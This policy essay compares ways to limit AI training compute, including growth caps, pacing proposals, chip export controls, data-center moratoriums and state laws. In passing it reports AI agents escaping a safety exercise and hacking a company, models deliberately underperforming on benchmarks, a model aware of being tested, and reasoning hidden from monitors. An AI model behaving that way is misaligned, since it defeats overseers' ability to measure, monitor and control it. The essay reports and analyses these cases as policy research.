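Members of Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban starts at the same number as Nardo's curve but does not rise on a schedule. Members would review the limit at least once a year and might well lower it, since better methods make dangerous systems possible with less compute. An international agency could lift the ban only with compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The ban would cover possession and use as well as training, so OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, whose training compute was about 20 times the limit.

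One definition in the draft counts only 32-bit floating-point operations, but developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the cap would have missed most of the compute it was meant to limit.

The arguments below bear on whether governments were right to do without a growth limit, which is a separate matter from why they did.

### Information before restriction

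In 2023, governments did not know how much compute the leading companies were using or planned to use, so any ceiling on it would have been a guess. A ceiling set too high would have had no effect, and one set too low would have stopped harmless research. Reporting requirements impose little burden and provide the missing figures.

Several advocates of slowing down still put measurement first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want independent auditors to verify such disclosures. They argue that if legislators later decide to require a slowdown, they can write the law faster with a tested disclosure process already in place.

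But information helps only if somebody can act on it, and the American order gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a training run. A government also doesn't need full information to begin. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, says the United States could require companies to slow down with essentially no preparation, although preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

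A legislator could also have combined the two by setting a ceiling too high to restrict anyone at first. If the ceiling had started at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 and risen by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, no known model would have exceeded it until Grok-3 in February 2025, when it would have stood at about 1.8 × 10^26. Officials would have had 15 months of company reports to help them correct the numbers before the limit stopped anyone. The need for information, though a good reason to require reports early, is therefore a poor reason never to set a limit.

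### Whose last run sets the baseline

A growth limit needs a baseline, and using each company's own last run would protect incumbents. xAI's Grok 4, for example, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a rival whose largest run used a tenth of that would need five years to match it, and by then xAI could be training models with ten times Grok 4's compute. A start-up that had never trained a model would have no baseline. Companies would also have a reason to carry out one huge, wasteful run just before the law took effect, and a company that had used less compute because of better methods would get a lower limit.

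A common ceiling based on the industry's largest training run would avoid most of this. Smaller developers could grow freely up to the ceiling, so the leader's advantage in compute would shrink. The leader would keep its customers, data and trade secrets, but it would also keep them if there were no limit.

Nardo's curve started below GPT-4, and a reader complained that every developer except OpenAI would therefore have to accept being a "2nd-class" entity until 2029, which few would agree to. A curve that starts at or above the largest existing training run avoids this problem.

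A limit on growth also requires an accurate figure for the compute used in the largest training run. If growth were limited to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the average error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates would equal 20 months of growth. Reports from the companies would fix this, which is another reason to collect them before setting a limit.

### Checking compliance

Companies would have more reason to lie under a growth limit than under a reporting rule, so inspectors would have to verify their figures.

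Inspectors couldn't rely on spotting data centers either. By Lee's figures, the largest data center of December 2025 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Its owner could spend the rest of the year serving customers, and nobody could tell from outside when it was doing which. Under Jack Clark's assumptions, about 4,000 H100 chips could complete the same run in a year, and a government could hide that many chips far more easily than the largest data centers.

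Deciding what counts as one training run is also difficult. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue training older models instead of starting from scratch. Nardo's footprint would cover this continued training. But if a company used a large old model to write training data for a small new one, it is unclear whether the new model's footprint would include the old model's compute. The EU's broader counting method addresses part of this problem.

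Checking compliance within one country looks manageable because few companies would be near the ceiling. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type and hours, and let auditors inspect the log. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. For checks between countries, the group wants physical devices, such as taps on the network cables between chips, because governments can tamper with the hardware.

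Compliance with a growth limit is harder to verify than a report, but easier to verify than compliance with many other restrictions. The auditor has to find the largest runs and add up their operations, without judging whether the work was dangerous or what it was for.

### Getting the same result with less compute

A limit on compute is less effective if companies can improve their models in other ways. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws assumed AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning. A limit on total operations also treats pretraining and reasoning training alike, but Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* argued that an operation used for reasoning training may improve a model more than one used for pretraining.

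According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which a ceiling on single runs would not limit.

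As a remedy, Nardo's readers proposed in 2023 that a regulator measure AI progress with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods, and lower the compute ceiling when models improved too quickly. Nardo liked the idea and suggested limiting compute directly while using the basket to adjust the limit. The regulator would have to decide which benchmarks go in the basket and replace them as models reach full marks. Companies would also have an incentive to make their models score badly on purpose.

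Even without a remedy, a growth limit would still stretch two years of progress by about ten months if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

### Who would pay

The costs of a growth limit would fall on a handful of AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. On that theory, companies would defeat a growth limit even if it were good policy.

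This is a prediction about politics, so it doesn't show that the law would be bad. It is also less certain than it looks, because developers have mixed interests. Each one spends more on training partly because its rivals do, so a limit on all of them would save them some money, a benefit chip makers would not share.

By 2026, some developers were asking for restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, the company announced that it would wait briefly before using new models for AI research and delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect a modest delay to ruin the company.

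Olson's theory may still describe what would have happened in 2023 if somebody had introduced a growth limit.

### Slowing alone

Senator Blumenthal objected to a pause on the grounds that the rest of the world would not wait, which is the argument against growth limits that most people think of first. The arithmetic supports this objection, since a fourfold American lead in compute would disappear in 18 months if American training runs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and Chinese runs by 0.6.

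The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to slow down anyway. It estimates that the United States leads China in capability by about four to eight months, but thinks much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American discoveries. If American companies stopped completely, it estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because they would have less to copy. The United States could use that year to improve safety and security, and speed up again if China came close. Better security might even lengthen the lead by making it harder for foreign governments to steal American models. The group concedes that a country acting alone can gain at most about a year.

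An agreement could gain much more time if both countries had reason to keep it. A simple game shows what would give them that reason. Countries A and B each choose either to restrain their training runs or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
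| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

Verification alone does not prevent a race. Even if one side knew for certain that the other was holding back, it would still gain by racing, so something also has to change the payoffs.

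One possibility is that both governments come to believe that racing is dangerous to everyone, including the winner. Suppose any racing creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each country 20. That takes an expected 2 points from both countries whenever at least one of them races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

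Now A prefers to restrain if B does, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that restrains alone still does worst. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Verification is valuable here because it can give each side that confidence. If the expected loss were below 1 point, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma and inspections alone would achieve nothing.

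Repetition can also make restraint stable, even with the payoffs in the first table. Suppose the countries play every month, and each will race permanently once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 a month until its rival detects it after k months, and 1 a month from then on. If each country values next month's payoff at a fraction d of this month's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

d^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

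The rival has ten months to detect the cheating if d = 0.9, and three months if d = 0.7. A country that believes a few months' lead could permanently decide the contest will put little weight on later months, so an agreement with it needs very fast detection.

Anthropic's low compute figures matter for the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement. The plan would make research on algorithms public, assuming that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. backslashN objected that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

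The competition argument is therefore strong against a growth limit that one country adopts alone for years, but weaker against a temporary limit or an international agreement with inspections. Export controls on chips also weaken it, because they make it harder for a rival to compete.

### Limiting the share of compute

In 2026, advocates of slowing AI development began to call it "pacing", after an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. Most of their proposals would not limit the size of training runs.

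The AI Futures Project wants to limit how much of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable. Its summer proposal would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

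In November, Larsen and Dean simplified this to a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, for example 15 percent. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for such research before the cap. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and should be used to negotiate something more durable.

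A share limit covers experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, and it needs no baseline from earlier years. But it doesn't limit total compute, so a company that doubled its chips could double its capabilities research. If total compute grew fourfold a year, that growth would offset a cut from 64 to 15 percent in about a year.

It also depends on the definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because it would leave companies no room to do safety work or give outsiders access to their models. But companies could exploit each exception that Westover and Sheffield allow.

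### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A loss of 0.70 in natural logarithms means that the model typically gives the token that comes next a probability of about 50 percent.

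OpenAI measures this on code that its models have not seen in training. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model scored 0.732. Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki suggests that developers commit to a common limit, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

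Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, the unreleased model's successor would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, illustrate the problem well. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

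| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making their models much less useful. Customers pay for a finished model's abilities, not its pretraining loss, and a developer could change the training objective or the end of the training schedule and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but might otherwise be brilliant. Auditors would notice that change but would probably miss some subtler ones. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim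 points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to apply more reinforcement learning to weaker models, which could be less safe. When Anthropic audited four recent models with similar training after pretraining, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He admits that this is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it can let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

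Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI systems are doing. Larsen and colleagues agree with many of the criticisms but would still welcome a loss limit, because companies could amend it once it existed.

### Waiting before a model builds the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Parekh notes that under the proposed law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successor. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

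Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months if no other work went on in the meantime.

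A fixed wait has its largest effect when progress is fastest. If a company produces a new generation every two years, a 90-day wait hardly matters. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had new unreleased models in August, September and November 2026, and 90 days is as long as that whole period. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It likes that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to hold companies back very little.

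A waiting period before new models can be used for AI research is easy to state and doesn't require measuring compute. Auditors would still have to decide which models count as new, and whether an engineer who asks one for help with a training script is using it for AI research.

### Why they did not choose training compute

These proposals give up the main practical advantage of training compute, which is that a company can count it. Their proponents accept this because they are worried about gains from better algorithms, which a yearly limit on the largest run would not control. In 2023, the obvious way to get a much more capable model was to train a much larger one. By 2026, companies were also using AI to find better algorithms, which could improve models without a larger run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone responding to Pachocki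 who argues that loss is a better measure than compute because much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

At Nardo's proposed growth rate, a limit starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 would have risen from about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2026 to about 1.1 × 10^26 in December. Many of that year's Claude models used little enough compute to have been legal under this limit, which had seemed drastic when Nardo proposed it. However, Anthropic might not have found such efficient methods if nobody had been able to train larger models.

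A yearly limit on growth also doesn't suit the people who want to slow down, because they have delays of weeks in mind. Pachocki wants companies to stop at a particular point until they can monitor what they have built, and Amodei wants time to test each new model before it is put to use. A ceiling that rises by 58 percent every year would provide neither kind of delay. It would rise at the same rate whether or not safety research had made progress, so it would hold companies back even after the research had advanced.

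None of this could have influenced the officials who chose fixed thresholds in 2023 and 2024. Larger training runs were then still the most visible source of progress, and the case for limiting their growth was stronger than it is now.

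## Measures that did restrict compute

In October 2022, a year before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration began restricting the AI chips that Chinese companies could buy. American officials already had experience limiting compute, then, when they chose to ask their own companies only for reports. Since then, the federal government has written a schedule of rising compute limits for much of the world, New York has paused construction of large data centers, and two members of Congress have proposed pausing advanced AI development.

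### Chip export controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. According to a later BIS rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency feared China would use the chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its citizens. In 2023, BIS extended the controls to more countries and to the foreign branches of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. In December 2024, it added the fast memory that AI chips need to the controls.

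These controls are based on a chip's speed, not the number of operations in a training run. Speed is measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area, because otherwise a buyer could replace one big chip with several small ones. Counting bits also avoids a problem with the training thresholds, since a chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP in either format.

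A limit on chip quality doesn't cap compute, because a developer can link more of the slower chips or run them for longer. BIS cites credible reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and until November 2026 they could rent such chips in other countries. By Epoch AI's count, ByteDance and Huawei both passed 10^25 FLOP despite the controls. The controls may have caused some of China's lag behind the United States, but American companies might have led by as much without them.

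BIS relaxed the controls somewhat in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for China (Federal Register, 2026). One condition limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Because this limit is relative, permitted sales to China could grow fourfold in a year if American purchases did, so the condition protects an American advantage without slowing growth on either side.

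### A schedule of limits for other countries

BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was probably the closest any government has come to limiting compute growth.

The rule divided countries into three groups, listed in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely for use in those countries. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others remained nearly shut out. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, received a quota.

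Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP in total, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Once BIS had licensed that many, it would refuse further applications. A government that gave the US government suitable security assurances could have its quota doubled, and a buyer of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence. Under Jack Clark's assumptions, a country that put its entire quota into one cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. BIS meant the quotas to allow countries to develop any model "short of the frontier".

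Companies from outside the allied group that passed a strict security review had separate limits, which did not count against the country's quota. These limits rose every quarter until 2027. They applied to each company in each country:

| Period | Limit in millions of TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Largest 90-day run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
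| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

The TPP limits come from the rule. The last column applies Clark's assumptions to a company that used all its chips for one run. The limits equal such round numbers of H100s that officials almost certainly started from a count of those chips.

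The limit rises eightfold in two years and then stays level through 2027. The rise is about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than Nardo's 0.2 but slower than the 0.6 at which the largest training runs had been growing. A company in Brazil that wanted a bigger cluster would have had to wait for the next quarter, however safe its models were. This worked like a growth limit, but it applied to chips instead of operations, so the company could still have trained a larger model by running the same chips for longer.

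BIS based the schedule on a forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow, and aimed to keep these companies about 12 months behind. The forecast may have been too high. In the third quarter of 2026, a company at its limit could have completed a 90-day run almost three times as large as the biggest run Epoch AI knew of that July, though developers may have kept bigger runs secret or used their clusters for other work. A ceiling set three years ahead can easily end up too high to restrict anyone, and a domestic growth limit would carry the same risk.

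American companies faced no limit at home. Those that used the equivalent authorisation for companies from the allied group had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. Because these limits were shares of a company's total, a company that doubled its chips at home could also double them abroad.

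### The reasons BIS gave

BIS argued mainly that having chips in more countries would give China and other adversaries more chances to obtain them through theft or diversion. BIS also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, which export-control law treats as a matter of national security.

BIS also justified the rule with an argument usually made by people who want to slow AI down. It wrote that spreading the technology in stages would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" and leave time to develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world. Nardo and other advocates of a growth limit want time for the same purpose. By January 2025, then, at least one part of the American government had accepted that delay could make AI safer and had worked out a numerical schedule for it, which it applied only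 to other countries. This makes it harder to believe that the idea was too obscure or too technical for officials to use, though it doesn't show what the drafters of the 2023 order had considered.

BIS also gave the clearest official explanation of the 10^26 threshold, fifteen months after the executive order introduced it. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least that many operations, and BIS would normally have refused one for destinations outside the allied group. It reasoned that models trained with less compute were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Technical experts across the government had agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS named no tests that supported this, and no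 one could have tested most of the models it had in mind.

The weights rule also contained a relative threshold. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with public weights, because an adversary would gain nothing by stealing the closed model's weights. As open models improved, the threshold would have risen above 10^26 operations. It could not have fallen below that number, so the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

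### How the Diffusion Rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The schedule therefore never stopped a shipment, though it may have affected some companies' investment plans in the preceding four months.

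Morrison Foerster's later memo, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that industry and American allies had protested the Diffusion Rule. Their protests complicate the idea that a government can easily restrict compute when the burden falls abroad. Much of the burden fell on friendly governments, which could complain to Washington, and on American chip makers, which would have lost sales. The controls aimed at China, by contrast, had lasted, with changes, since 2022. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, only in November 2026.

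### Renting chips from abroad

The regulation that removed it also closed the largest gap in the controls on China. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a memo from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia even though it could not buy them.

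Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to customers based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, which under Clark's assumptions would need half a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and more than five years for one of 10^26. BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between connected sites. Data centers that were already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

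The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to evade existing restrictions. The document doesn't mention the pace of AI development.

Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. According to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until 2027. Ahmed (2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months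 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

These forecasts were made when the rule was a week old, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off, although BIS can still grant licences. One source attributed part of Z.AI's delay to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times larger. A shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to find efficient methods like this one.

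If Moonshot is right, losing its overseas chips would double the time between its models. That is a longer delay than Nardo's limit would cause, which would add about ten months to two years of the industry's progress. But the world might not use any less compute. The Business Times also carried a report that data center operators in Asia were approaching American clients to replace the Chinese demand they expected to lose.

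### Pauses on building data centers

New York restricted the growth of computing capacity within the state for reasons unrelated to what AI might do. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes this as the first statewide moratorium in the country. During the pause, state officials will study how such centers affect the power grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals. At the time, data centers and other large electricity users in New York were requesting connections for more than 12 gigawatts.

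New York's data center moratorium lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected projects at $10 billion. The order therefore stopped construction, which the Diffusion Rule never did.

The limit probably has little effect on frontier AI, because a developer can build in another state or rent capacity in an existing data center. It also still allows a lot of computing. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them. Under Clark's assumptions, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 40 days.

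Other states have come close to similar measures. By July 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, Data Center Watch found, but towns and counties had enacted most of the limits. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it. Local opposition doesn't guarantee that a restriction will pass, even when the costs are easy to see.

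In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to its official title, the bill is meant to protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That legislation would have to include federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval of new sites, among other requirements (Congress.wiki, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware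 to countries without similar laws, which partly answers the objection that other countries would get ahead.

Sanders's bill would have been much stricter than a growth limit, because it would have stopped the expansion of American data centers entirely. Training runs could still have grown for a while, though. By Lee's figures, a year-long run in the largest data center of December 2025 would be about ten times larger than the one for xAI's Grok 4. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Congress.wiki listed no progress after that.

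### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to restrict AI development directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, says the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and require the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. MeriTalk reported that the bill would also create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI.

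*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and contains no compute figure. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's pause would last until the new regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. During that time, it would restrict the largest training runs more tightly than any proposed limit on compute growth.

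The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize today's AI. That is a fair reading of the first definition, since the best current models already match people at many kinds of intellectual work and the bill doesn't specify how many kinds make a "broad range". This leaves developers unsure whether their models are legal. A compute threshold would be much clearer, but unlike the sponsors' definition, it would miss capable models trained with little compute.

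The bill has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as unclear when Sanders announced it, and reported that he had cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

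No country, including China and Britain, is known to have a national limit on training compute. This is weak evidence that none exists, because research on compute rules concentrates on American and European texts. China, for example, could limit a state-backed laboratory through an unpublished instruction.

### Who pays and what is easy to control

Export controls mainly burden foreign developers, and New York's pause addresses harms that residents can see around them. No government has made its own AI companies train smaller models for safety reasons. This suggests that governments will restrict compute when the restrictions burden foreign rivals or benefit local voters.

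A simpler explanation is that chips and buildings are easier to control than training runs. Chips are physical objects that come from very few manufacturers and have to cross a border. Data centers need land, permits and a grid connection. A training run takes place in an existing data center, and an inspector has to distinguish it from the other work the chips there do.

This probably explains why governments restricted chips and buildings instead of operations, but not why they chose these particular places. The US government could count chips delivered to Texas at least as easily as chips delivered to India, yet the Diffusion Rule set quotas only for India. When China was the target, American officials also regulated things that are hard to control. The remote-access rule depends on knowing who a foreign data center's customers are, and the rule on model weights covered files that anyone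 with access could copy.

Another possible explanation is that officials restricted what they already had the legal power to restrict. BIS acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave it wide powers over technology leaving the country, and Governor Hochul could order a pause without waiting for the legislature. No statute clearly let the president limit training within the United States. This explanation doesn't account for the choices of the EU and California legislatures.

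The two data-center moratoriums provide a rough test because both target buildings inside the United States, which are equally easy to control in either case. New York's moratorium, justified by concerns about power, water and air, is in force, while the national bill, justified by the dangers of AI, has stalled. This difference favors the explanation based on who bears the burden and who benefits. But a governor can sign an order alone, most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject, and Maine's moratorium also failed.

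## Later laws and bills as a test of the explanations

The lawmakers who chose fixed thresholds in 2023 and 2024 had little time and few figures on training compute, and no leading developer was asking for a law to slow it down. If those conditions explain their choice, lawmakers should choose differently when the conditions change. By late 2026, researchers had measured how quickly thresholds become outdated, the US government had published a schedule of rising chip limits that anyone could copy, and several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown.

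The test is imperfect, partly because lawmakers copy each other. The figure of 10^26 operations passed from President Biden's order to SB 1047 and then to two state laws, so its repeated use is weaker evidence than four independent choices would be. Still, each legislature could have changed the design when it borrowed the number.

### California and New York

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's use of size as a measure of risk, but he accepted the same threshold in SB 53, which placed different demands on companies above it.

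New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change within a year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
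|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish safety protocols |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
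| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
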